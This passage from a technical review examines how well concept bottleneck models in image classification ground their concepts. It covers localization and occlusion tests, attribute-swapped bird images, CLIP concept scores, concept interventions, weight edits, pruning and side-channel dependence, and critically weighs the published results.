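The bird scores, by contrast, are too lenient. CBM-Bench lists only whole-bird outlines for CUB, so a "red wing" score based on the head counts as correctly located. The higher scores on birds therefore don't show that the models find the right part. When measured with Grad-CAM, most of the evidence falls outside the bird.

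That last result depends heavily on the method. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the coarse map by a detailed pixel-level one, and it places more than half of the attribution on the bird for every model. Input × Gradient, which multiplies each pixel's value by its effect on the score, places less than a third there. The methods also rank the models differently. The rank correlation between Grad-CAM and Input × Gradient is −0.03 on the birds and −0.37 on Pascal-Part. With only six models these correlations are rough, but they give no basis for choosing a model by its pointing score. The low scores on the two datasets with outlined parts are more dependable, since all three methods produce them.

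None of these six models uses concepts written by a language model, so the results apply to LaBo, Label-free CBM and VLG-CBM only by analogy. The analogy is closest for VLG-CBM, whose labels also depend on the class.

### Hiding part of the image

Another approach is to measure how much a concept's score changes when part of the image is hidden. Raman and colleagues blacked out the area around the part that the concept describes, then an area belonging to an unrelated part, and averaged the change in score for each. If the score depends on the right part, the first change should be much larger than the second.

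| Model and images | Right part hidden | Unrelated part hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, drawn shapes | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Ordinary model, everyday objects | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Ordinary model, birds | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Concept embedding model, birds | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| Label-free CBM, birds | 0.053 | 0.052 |

On the bird images, it made almost no difference which part was missing. A model could still predict the tail's colour with the tail blacked out, presumably from the rest of the body. In the drawn images, each position held a triangle or a square independently of the others, so one shape gave no information about another, and each concept's score depended mainly on the shape it described. This supports the view that correlated concepts are a large part of the problem.

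Even when concepts are independent, a concept's score can depend on pixels outside the right region. Raman and colleagues searched for the most damaging changes to those pixels and could move the drawn-shape model's score across the full range from 0 to 1. Such images would never occur naturally, so this test measures the model's worst case more than its usual behaviour.

The Label-free CBM row is direct evidence about concepts from a language model. Saralajew and colleagues cite a second such result from Jeon and colleagues, who found that label-free models' concept scores kept 87–90% of their value after the concept's region was deleted from the image.

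Saralajew and colleagues also tried to restrict models to local evidence by replacing the usual backbone with BagNet, a network that computes each feature from one small patch of the image. With this change, the accuracy of a separate classifier that predicted species from the concept scores fell from 72% to 43%. That is close to the 37.5% they obtained from the crowdworkers' annotations of each photograph, which suggests that most of the extra class information had come from outside the patch.

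But a model that relies on a small patch of the image can still rely on the wrong one. With majority-vote labels, the local models used the head as a proxy for body, wing and tail concepts, probably because a bird's head is often enough to identify the bird. Yan and colleagues address this by training with outlines of the correct regions. Their model computes a map of evidence for each concept and averages the map to get the concept's score. Training concentrates the evidence inside the outline and uses altered images to make the score depend on that region.

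### Birds with one attribute swapped

If a model infers "blue crown" from the rest of a blue jay, it should make a mistake when shown a blue jay with a yellow crown. For *SUB*, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) created 38,400 such images, covering 33 species and 32 substituted attributes.

An image generator prompted for a blue jay with a yellow crown tends to draw an ordinary blue jay. The researchers therefore generated two pictures in parallel from the same random noise, one of the altered blue jay and one of a bird for which a yellow crown is easier to draw. At each step they averaged the generator's predictions for the two pictures wherever they were similar. They averaged less as the pictures took shape, and discarded the second picture at the end. For each combination of bird and attribute, they made 500 images and kept the 50 with the highest confidence scores for the new attribute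 from a vision-language model. People then checked samples and removed unreliable combinations.

The test measures whether a model predicts the new attribute and whether it still predicts the one that was replaced. The first four rows of the table come from Bader and colleagues and are for models trained on majority-vote labels. The fifth row gives the range for the six models that Alshami and colleagues tested.

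| | New attribute reported | Replaced attribute still reported |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, independent | 40.8% | 48.4% |
| Ordinary model, joint | 34.3% | 46.0% |
| Concept embedding model | 45.7% | 12.8% |
| Separate network for each concept | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Six models in CBM-Bench | 28–34% | 39–50% |
| People | 94.0% | 3.2% |

Bader and colleagues compare the first column with the 50% that a coin toss would get. But most concept labels are "no", so a model can score badly there just by rarely answering "yes", as the separate networks did. Comparing the columns is more informative. The ordinary models, and all six in CBM-Bench, reported the missing attribute more often than the visible one. We would expect this if they recognised a blue jay and gave it a blue jay's usual concepts.

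Training on the crowdworkers' separate labels for each photograph didn't solve the problem. The resulting models predicted the new attribute 33% of the time under independent training and 27% under joint training. Shared labels are therefore not the only cause. Another may be that a species' features occur together in the photographs.

Some of the errors may come from the images being artificial. A bird classifier identified the generator's ordinary pictures of these 33 species every time, so the birds are at least recognisable. Testing the concept scores on unaltered generated birds would show how much the artificial style contributes to the errors.

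### Whether CLIP responds to the concept or its usual surroundings

All the models in that table learned from human labels. Bader and colleagues also tested CLIP and five similar models, a type that some methods use to score or label concepts. Each model chose among all the options for an attribute, such as every crown colour, or "none". The models picked the new attribute 39–47% of the time, compared with 9.3% for guessing and 92.4% for people. They picked the attribute it had replaced 18–27% of the time. CLIP-type models thus respond more to the visible attribute than to the one the species normally has, but the species still strongly influences their choices.

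A test on real photographs in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2025) gave a worse result. The test used concepts closely tied to a class, such as the parts of an animal. It compared CLIP's average score for a concept across three groups of images: those of the class that show the concept, those of the class that don't, and those of another class that lacks it. The failure rate is how often a group without the concept had a higher average than the group with it.

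| Images | Class, concept visible | Class, concept not visible | Other class | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monuments | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 40% |
| Birds | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 50% |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 40% |

On the birds, CLIP's score fell by nearly three points when the class changed but did not fall when the concept was no longer visible. LaBo uses these scores as its concepts, and Label-free CBM learns to copy them. The two bird tests are compatible because the generated images clearly show a different attribute that competes with the usual one, whereas when a wing is hidden, CLIP can use only the rest of the bird.

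To reduce the problem, Kazmierczak and colleagues split CLIP's score into contributions from each image patch and each attention head, a component that combines information across patches. They try to separate the object's contributions from those of its context. They report that bottleneck models built on the object's contributions lose only a little accuracy.

*Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) reports a much better result, 96.7% pointing accuracy for the concept "a blue-gray body" in photographs of indigo buntings. Pointing accuracy is usually the share of images in which the strongest point of the map lies inside the outline. The body is an easy concept to locate because it makes up most of the bird, and a result from one species can't show how well CLIP locates beaks or wing bars.

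### Whether a discovered concept has one meaning

Concepts found inside a network have no human-drawn outlines to compare with, so Alshami and colleagues check whether the regions behind a concept look alike across images. They represent each region by the average of its DINOv2 features, weighted by each pixel's attribution. Their visual consistency score is the average cosine similarity between these representations over all pairs of images.

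A concept can have low consistency because it covers varied examples of one thing or because it mixes several things. CBM-Bench measures mixing in two ways, and all five models score as badly mixed only on the older measure.

- The older *concept polysemantic entropy* score has a vision-language model describe the regions in a concept's top 15 images in short phrases. It groups matching phrases, computes the entropy of the groups and divides by the highest entropy possible for that number of groups.
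- The newer *visual polysemanticity* score sorts the DINOv2 descriptions into two to six clusters. A concept counts as mixed if the best separation between clusters exceeds a threshold.

Alshami and colleagues blame the older score's reliance on language and on cut-out regions. They note that one phrase can cover things that look different, but this would make the score too low rather than too high. Dividing the entropy by its maximum may matter more. If five regions are called "car", five "van" and five "truck", the entropy is as high as three groups allow, so the concept gets the same top score as one with 15 unrelated phrases (ignoring a correction for concepts with very few groups). A concept for "red" could also look mixed if the descriptions name the red objects instead of the colour.

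Raising the visual score's threshold makes every model look better, because fewer concepts can exceed it. The table uses a low threshold of 0.10 and everyday photographs from the COCO dataset.

| Model | Concepts counted as mixed | Visual consistency |
|---|---|---|
| CFM | 33% | 0.27 |
| D-CBM | 38% | 0.19 |
| MSAE | 39% | 0.35 |
| Discover-then-Name | 62% | 0.19 |
| SALF-CBM | 65% | 0.16 |

CFM and MSAE use a newer kind of sparse autoencoder that learns nested groups of concepts, from broad to specific. D-CBM clusters pieces of images. Unlike the others, SALF-CBM, the model by Benou and Riklin Raviv, starts from a written list of concepts, as Label-free CBM does. Its last place in both columns is therefore the most direct evidence here about written concepts, though its backbone also differs from theirs.

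Rao and colleagues found in a user study that Discover-then-Name's concepts were clearly more consistent than CLIP's raw features, which seems at odds with its rate of 62%. But the raw features are a low standard, and some of the units had no clear theme.

Alshami and colleagues asked 45 people to judge 60 concepts. The participants' judgements had a correlation of 0.51 with the visual score and 0.18 with the language-based score, which favours the visual score. However, the reported p-value was 0.023 for the larger correlation and 0.002 for the smaller. With equal numbers of observations, the larger correlation would have the smaller p-value, so the two correlations may not be directly comparable.

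## Tests that correct, delete or bypass concepts

Anyone who can run a concept bottleneck model can change a concept's score and see whether the prediction changes. This is the most direct test of whether the prediction depends on the concept, because it needs no attribution map or outline of the region where the concept appears. If the label predictor is linear, its weights also show the effect of changing each score.

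Setting "webbed feet" to 1 changes a number inside the model without changing the image. The prediction would still switch from robin to duck if the concept had an unrelated name. This test therefore shows that the prediction depends on the unit, but not that the unit's name is right.

A more informative test replaces a concept's predicted score with its true value. If accuracy rises, the label predictor's weights must fit the concept's actual meaning, at least on average. The concept layer can still be wrong, because the correction replaces its output.

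### Replacing predicted values with true ones

Koh and colleagues simulated an expert by replacing the model's predicted concepts with the human labels. On the knee x-rays, they corrected concepts in a fixed order chosen on separate data. Correcting the first two of the ten concepts reduced the error in the grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independent model had the lowest error, probably because its label predictor had trained on true concept values.

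Correcting concepts can also make a model's predictions worse. When Koh and colleagues gave the concept labels very little weight in joint training, the resulting model did slightly worse after its predicted concept values were replaced with the true ones. Leakage can cause this. In the earlier "yellow beak" example, setting the score to 0.95 for both male blackbirds and mynas would make the score more accurate but remove the difference the model used to tell them apart.

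Corrections helped less with a linear label predictor than with a small neural network, although the models were about equally accurate beforehand. Koh and colleagues could not explain this difference. Corrections may also help less in LaBo, Label-free CBM and VLG-CBM, which all have linear label predictors.

In the bird experiments, Koh and colleagues corrected related concepts together, such as all the wing colours, and only where the part was visible. Accuracy improved substantially after several groups of corrections. But the "true" values were the majority-vote labels, so each correction gave the model information about the species as well as the photograph. Koh and colleagues call these results optimistic.

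A real corrector also makes mistakes. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) tested this on a synthetic benchmark about robots. The table shows results for an ordinary concept bottleneck model whose accuracy starts at 83.9%.

| Who corrects | Up to one concept per robot | Up to three | All concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A perfect corrector | 95.2% | 96.6% | 97.3% |
| An expert | 89.8% | 89.0% | 90.6% |
| A language model | 84.7% | 85.1% | 87.5% |

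With another design, ECBM, one perfect correction per robot lowered accuracy from 86.9% to 83.4%. With a third, ProbCBM, accuracy stayed at 87.5%. ProbCBM represents each corrected concept by a learned vector for "present" or "absent". Training had made the two vectors nearly identical, so a correction hardly changed the label predictor's input.

Results also depend on which concepts people correct first. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) compared several ways of choosing them and found that how well each way worked varied considerably with the training method, the data and the effort each correction required.

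### Scores with no true value

If a model gives "webbed feet" a CLIP similarity of 0.24, there is no true value to replace that score with, so any substitute is arbitrary. This includes the percentiles that Koh and colleagues used for the sequential and joint bird models.

Label-free CBM standardises its concept scores, so a score of zero means average. Oikarinen and colleagues show an ImageNet photograph of a strainer that the model classified as a poke bonnet, a type of hat. Changing the score for "a hat" from 2.70 to zero corrected the prediction. Zero is a reasonable stand-in for "absent" here because most ImageNet photographs contain no hat, but it would be a poor one for a concept that appears in half the images.

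Finding the score to correct is also difficult. *Chat-CBM* notes that models without concept labels often use hundreds or thousands of concepts, which makes it impractical to identify the ones worth changing. Chat-CBM uses a language model for the final reasoning, so a person can make corrections in words. Within five corrections, it became more accurate than rival models trained on all the labelled images. But a sentence can also supply new information. Adding text from Wikipedia also improved accuracy greatly, although that text doesn't describe the particular photograph. *Simulating Concept Bottlenecks with Vision-Language Models* reports high accuracy for LangCBM after corrections. This shows that its classifier makes good use of correct descriptions, but not that the model's own descriptions are correct.

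### Editing the weights

Correcting an image's concept scores repairs one prediction, whereas changing the label predictor affects every image. Oikarinen and colleagues looked for ImageNet errors in which the concept scores seemed right but the weights led to the wrong class. They then chose a concept important for the correct class, raised its weight for that class by Δw and lowered its weight for the wrongly predicted class by the same amount.

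One edit used the concept "a green color" to change a prediction from "cricket" to "grasshopper". Suppose, for illustration, the photograph scores 2 for green and cricket leads by 0.6. With Δw = 0.2, grasshopper gains 0.4 and cricket loses 0.4, so grasshopper leads by 0.2. For a brown insect that scores −1 for green, the same edit shifts the margin by 0.4 towards cricket.

Five such edits corrected 38 predictions on the validation images and made 17 correct predictions wrong. Overall accuracy rose from 71.98% to 72.02%, and accuracy on the 500 images of the ten classes involved rose by 4.2 percentage points. These were the edits that Oikarinen and colleagues had found beneficial, and they measured the benefit on validation images, so the gain on new images might be smaller.

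The edits show that a person can use the concept names to find a useful change among 4.5 million weights. This is modest evidence that the names are informative, since a name unrelated to the classes would give no such guidance. However, the grasshopper edit would work just as well if the "green" score responded to leaves in the background.

### Which models gain from corrections

Moreau and colleagues treat corrections as a practical test of faithfulness. They compared f-CBM, a model trained with a penalty on leakage, to three other models on news articles with photographs. They ranked the concepts by how much correcting each one improved accuracy on separate data, then corrected them in that order.

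Accuracy rose consistently only for f-CBM. It fell for CT-CBM, which uses a side channel during training and then removes it, and hardly changed for the adapted Label-free model. The independent model's accuracy rose at first, levelled off and then fell slightly.

Moreau and colleagues attribute f-CBM's gains to its low leakage. The result fits that explanation, but it is limited evidence because all four models were at least 97% accurate before any corrections and so could gain at most three percentage points. The "true" values also came from the annotating models' similarity scores instead of human labels.

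The independent model also had low leakage, and its label predictor had trained on the same values that the corrections put in, so leakage doesn't explain why its performance slipped. The Label-free result may partly reflect a mismatch in scale. The cubed cosine loss doesn't depend on the size of the scores, so a corrected value may be much smaller or larger than the values the label predictor trained on.

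Other low-leakage models also gain from corrections. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* reports that accuracy rises steadily as people correct more groups of concepts. Hard models, which leak very little, start with lower accuracy and improve more slowly when people correct only a few concepts. So leakage alone doesn't determine how much a model gains from corrections.

The concepts also have to be relevant to the class for corrections to improve accuracy. Almudévar and colleagues found that corrections hardly changed accuracy on two sets of computer-drawn objects, whose concepts are weak predictors of the class. On a set of animal photographs, all the models had little extra information in their scores and responded almost identically to corrections. A small gain can therefore mean that the scores were already right, that they leak, or that the concepts have little to do with the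 class.

### Keeping only the five largest weights

Explanations usually list the five concepts that contributed most to a prediction. Srivastava and colleagues kept the five largest weights for each species of CUB bird, set the rest to zero and counted how many predictions changed. This pruning changed 49% of Label-free CBM's predictions. They also tested three other models.

| Model | Predictions that changed |
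|---|---|
| VLG-CBM | 0.12% |
| Label-free CBM | 49.21% |
| LaBo | 81.40% |
| LM4CV | 98.34% |

LM4CV, the attribute search by Yan, Wang and colleagues, has a dense label predictor like LaBo's, so this test removes nearly all of its weights. Srivastava and colleagues include a bar for the "sum of other features" in their example explanations, and it is often large in the models other than VLG-CBM. A top-five list without this bar does not show how much it omits.

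VLG-CBM was bound to do well because Srivastava and colleagues had trained it with an average of five non-zero weights per class, while the other three models had no such limit. The test could remove weights only from species that had more than five, and it changed about seven predictions in the whole test set. A Label-free model trained with the same limit would presumably do well too, although it would be less accurate. The test therefore measures how sparse a label predictor is rather than how good its concepts are.

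The percentages also don't directly measure how misleading the displays are. A display shows the five concepts that contribute most for one photograph, where a contribution is a concept's score multiplied by its weight. The test keeps the five concepts with the largest weights for a species, whatever the photograph shows. If a robin has 30 non-zero weights, the five concepts that contribute most can differ between a robin on a branch and a robin in flight. The test discards many of these concepts and doesn't refit the remaining weights. It shows that a fixed list of five is too short for three of the models, but a list chosen for each photograph might omit less.

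*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* limits the number of concepts that contribute to each class total. It scores both the image and the class name on the same concepts, multiplies the two scores for each concept, and adds up only the n largest products. It then divides the sum by the lengths of the two score vectors to get the class total. A display of those n products therefore needs no bar for other features. With a limit of five concepts, the model averaged 71.1% accuracy on four datasets, 2.5 points more than VLG-CBM, but it has more freedom than VLG-CBM because it can choose a different five for every image.

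Even a complete list of concepts can contain wrong names. The model built on concepts like "bird pizza" also identified each bird from one or two concepts, so it would have passed the pruning test easily.

### Deletion and insertion curves

In CBM-Bench, Alshami and colleagues removed concepts one after another. They first measured the utility of each concept k,

u(k) = average of |s(x) − s₋ₖ(x)|

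where s is the total for the image's true class and s₋ₖ is the same total with concept k set to zero. They ranked the concepts separately for each class. A deletion curve shows how accuracy falls as the most useful concepts disappear, and an insertion curve shows how it rises as they return to an empty concept layer.

The deletion curve tests whether the top concepts are necessary, and the insertion curve tests whether they are sufficient. If "red breast" and "orange breast" carry the same evidence, deleting either one may change nothing, even though either would be enough on its own.

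Alshami and colleagues summarise each curve by its area, which is the average accuracy along it. They conclude that hard models depend more heavily on a few concepts than soft ones do. But a model that starts at 10% accuracy has a small area under its deletion curve however it uses its concepts. The table therefore divides each area by the model's accuracy with all concepts in place. A low figure means accuracy falls quickly as concepts are deleted.

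| Model | Type | Birds | PartImageNet | Pascal-Part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One concept after another | hard | 12% | 11% | 22% |
| Stochastic, first version | hard | 10% | 10% | 27% |
| Stochastic, second version | hard | 10% | 8% | 22% |
| Ordinary | soft | 14% | 9% | 14% |
| Minimal CBM | soft | 15% | 12% | 17% |
| Concept embedding | soft | 64% | 67% | 51% |

On this measure, the hard models collapse slightly faster on the birds, about as fast as two of the soft models on PartImageNet, and more slowly than those two on Pascal-Part. The concept embedding model, which has 16 numbers per concept and spreads its evidence widely, is the clear exception.

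In the insertion test on the birds, the ordinary model averages 74% along its curve but reaches only 70% with every concept in place, so it must do better with some concepts missing. This is probably because the order of insertion depends on the true class. When the photograph shows a robin, the test first inserts the concepts that matter most for robins, which reveals part of the answer.

Alshami and colleagues also ran the deletion test on five models that need no human concept labels. Accuracy fell sharply for most of them after a few deletions, but CFM's fell more gradually on the bird images and PartImageNet. These curves show how concentrated the evidence is, and a layer of unnamed directions could produce the same curves.

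### A combined score for intervention risk

Alshami and colleagues also propose a single number for how risky it is to rely on corrections:

risk = CTL + (1 − EPG) + (1 − purity)

The formula's three terms come from the benchmark's scores for leakage, location and purity, and a lower total is better. The formula predicts how a model will respond to corrections without testing any.

All three terms lie between 0 and 1, and Alshami and colleagues describe equal weights as a transparent default. They call the score a heuristic and allow other weights if these are fixed beforehand. The choice of weights can change which model has the lower risk. For example, if model A has a CTL of 0.02, an EPG of 0.35 and a purity of 0.30, and model B has 0.10, 0.40 and 0.32, equal weights give A the lower risk (1.37 versus 1.38). Doubling the weight of the location term, EPG, gives B the lower risk (1.98 versus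 2.02).

The models' ranking also depends on the attribution method. On the bird images, Minimal CBM has the worst location term of the six models with Grad-CAM, which the published score uses, but ties for the best with Input × Gradient.

Hard models generally get lower risk scores than soft ones, including on PartImageNet. But a classifier given PartImageNet's true concept labels is only about 12% accurate, so even perfect corrections could hardly help a hard model there. A model can therefore have a low risk score even when correcting its concepts is of little use.

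### Switching off the side channel

A correction may not have its full effect when a model has a side channel. Koh and colleagues point out that the side channel may also contain information about the concept. If someone sets "webbed feet" to zero, the side channel can still supply evidence of webbed feet.

Debot and Marra measure how much a model relies on this path by switching it off. They replace the side channel's output with a value that doesn't depend on the image, such as its average over the training data. The Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of images for which the prediction stays the same:

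SIS = P(prediction with the side channel = prediction without it)

A score of 60% means that four in ten predictions change. If that score is measured on 1,000 images, the paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 62%, but the inequality it cites gives about 56% to 64%. The score also has to be compared with chance, because on a balanced yes-or-no task, a model that gave the same answer to every image once the side channel was off would still score about 50%.

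The study tested five designs on two tasks. One was to predict attributes such as "young" from photographs of celebrities, where the other facial attributes don't fully determine the answer. The other was to add two handwritten digits, where the concepts identify the digits and so determine the sum. Models trained only for accuracy had low scores on both tasks, even when the concepts were sufficient and the label predictor was flexible enough to use them, because nothing in the training discouraged use of the side channel.

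A linear label predictor can need the side channel even when the concept list is complete. For example, if the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present, no weighted sum of the two can separate the "yes" cases from the "no" cases. A side channel can supply the missing combinations. Among the designs with simple label predictors, those that depended on the side channel were accurate on the addition task, and the rest were not.

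To reduce dependence on the side channel, Debot and Marra penalize the difference between predictions made with and without it. For a linear model of the celebrity photographs, this lowered accuracy only slightly, from 84.94% to 84.75%. Many of the largest weights for "young" had belonged to unnamed side-channel units, but with the penalty the largest belonged to concepts such as grey hair. The models also became more responsive to corrections.

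A model can respond well to corrected concepts and still rely heavily on the side channel. For example, a model might answer "robin" if either the concepts or the side channel strongly indicate one. Correcting the concepts could then lead it to identify every robin it had missed, even if the side channel determined most of its correct answers.

Debot and Marra show that the hybrid post-hoc model fits their framework, but they did not test the model. In its published results on CIFAR-100, the side channel added nine percentage points of accuracy, so the model's SIS on that dataset can be at most about 91%.

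LaBo, Label-free CBM and VLG-CBM would score 100% because they have no side channel. This measure doesn't detect extra information in the concept scores, so Debot and Marra used hard concepts in their experiments.
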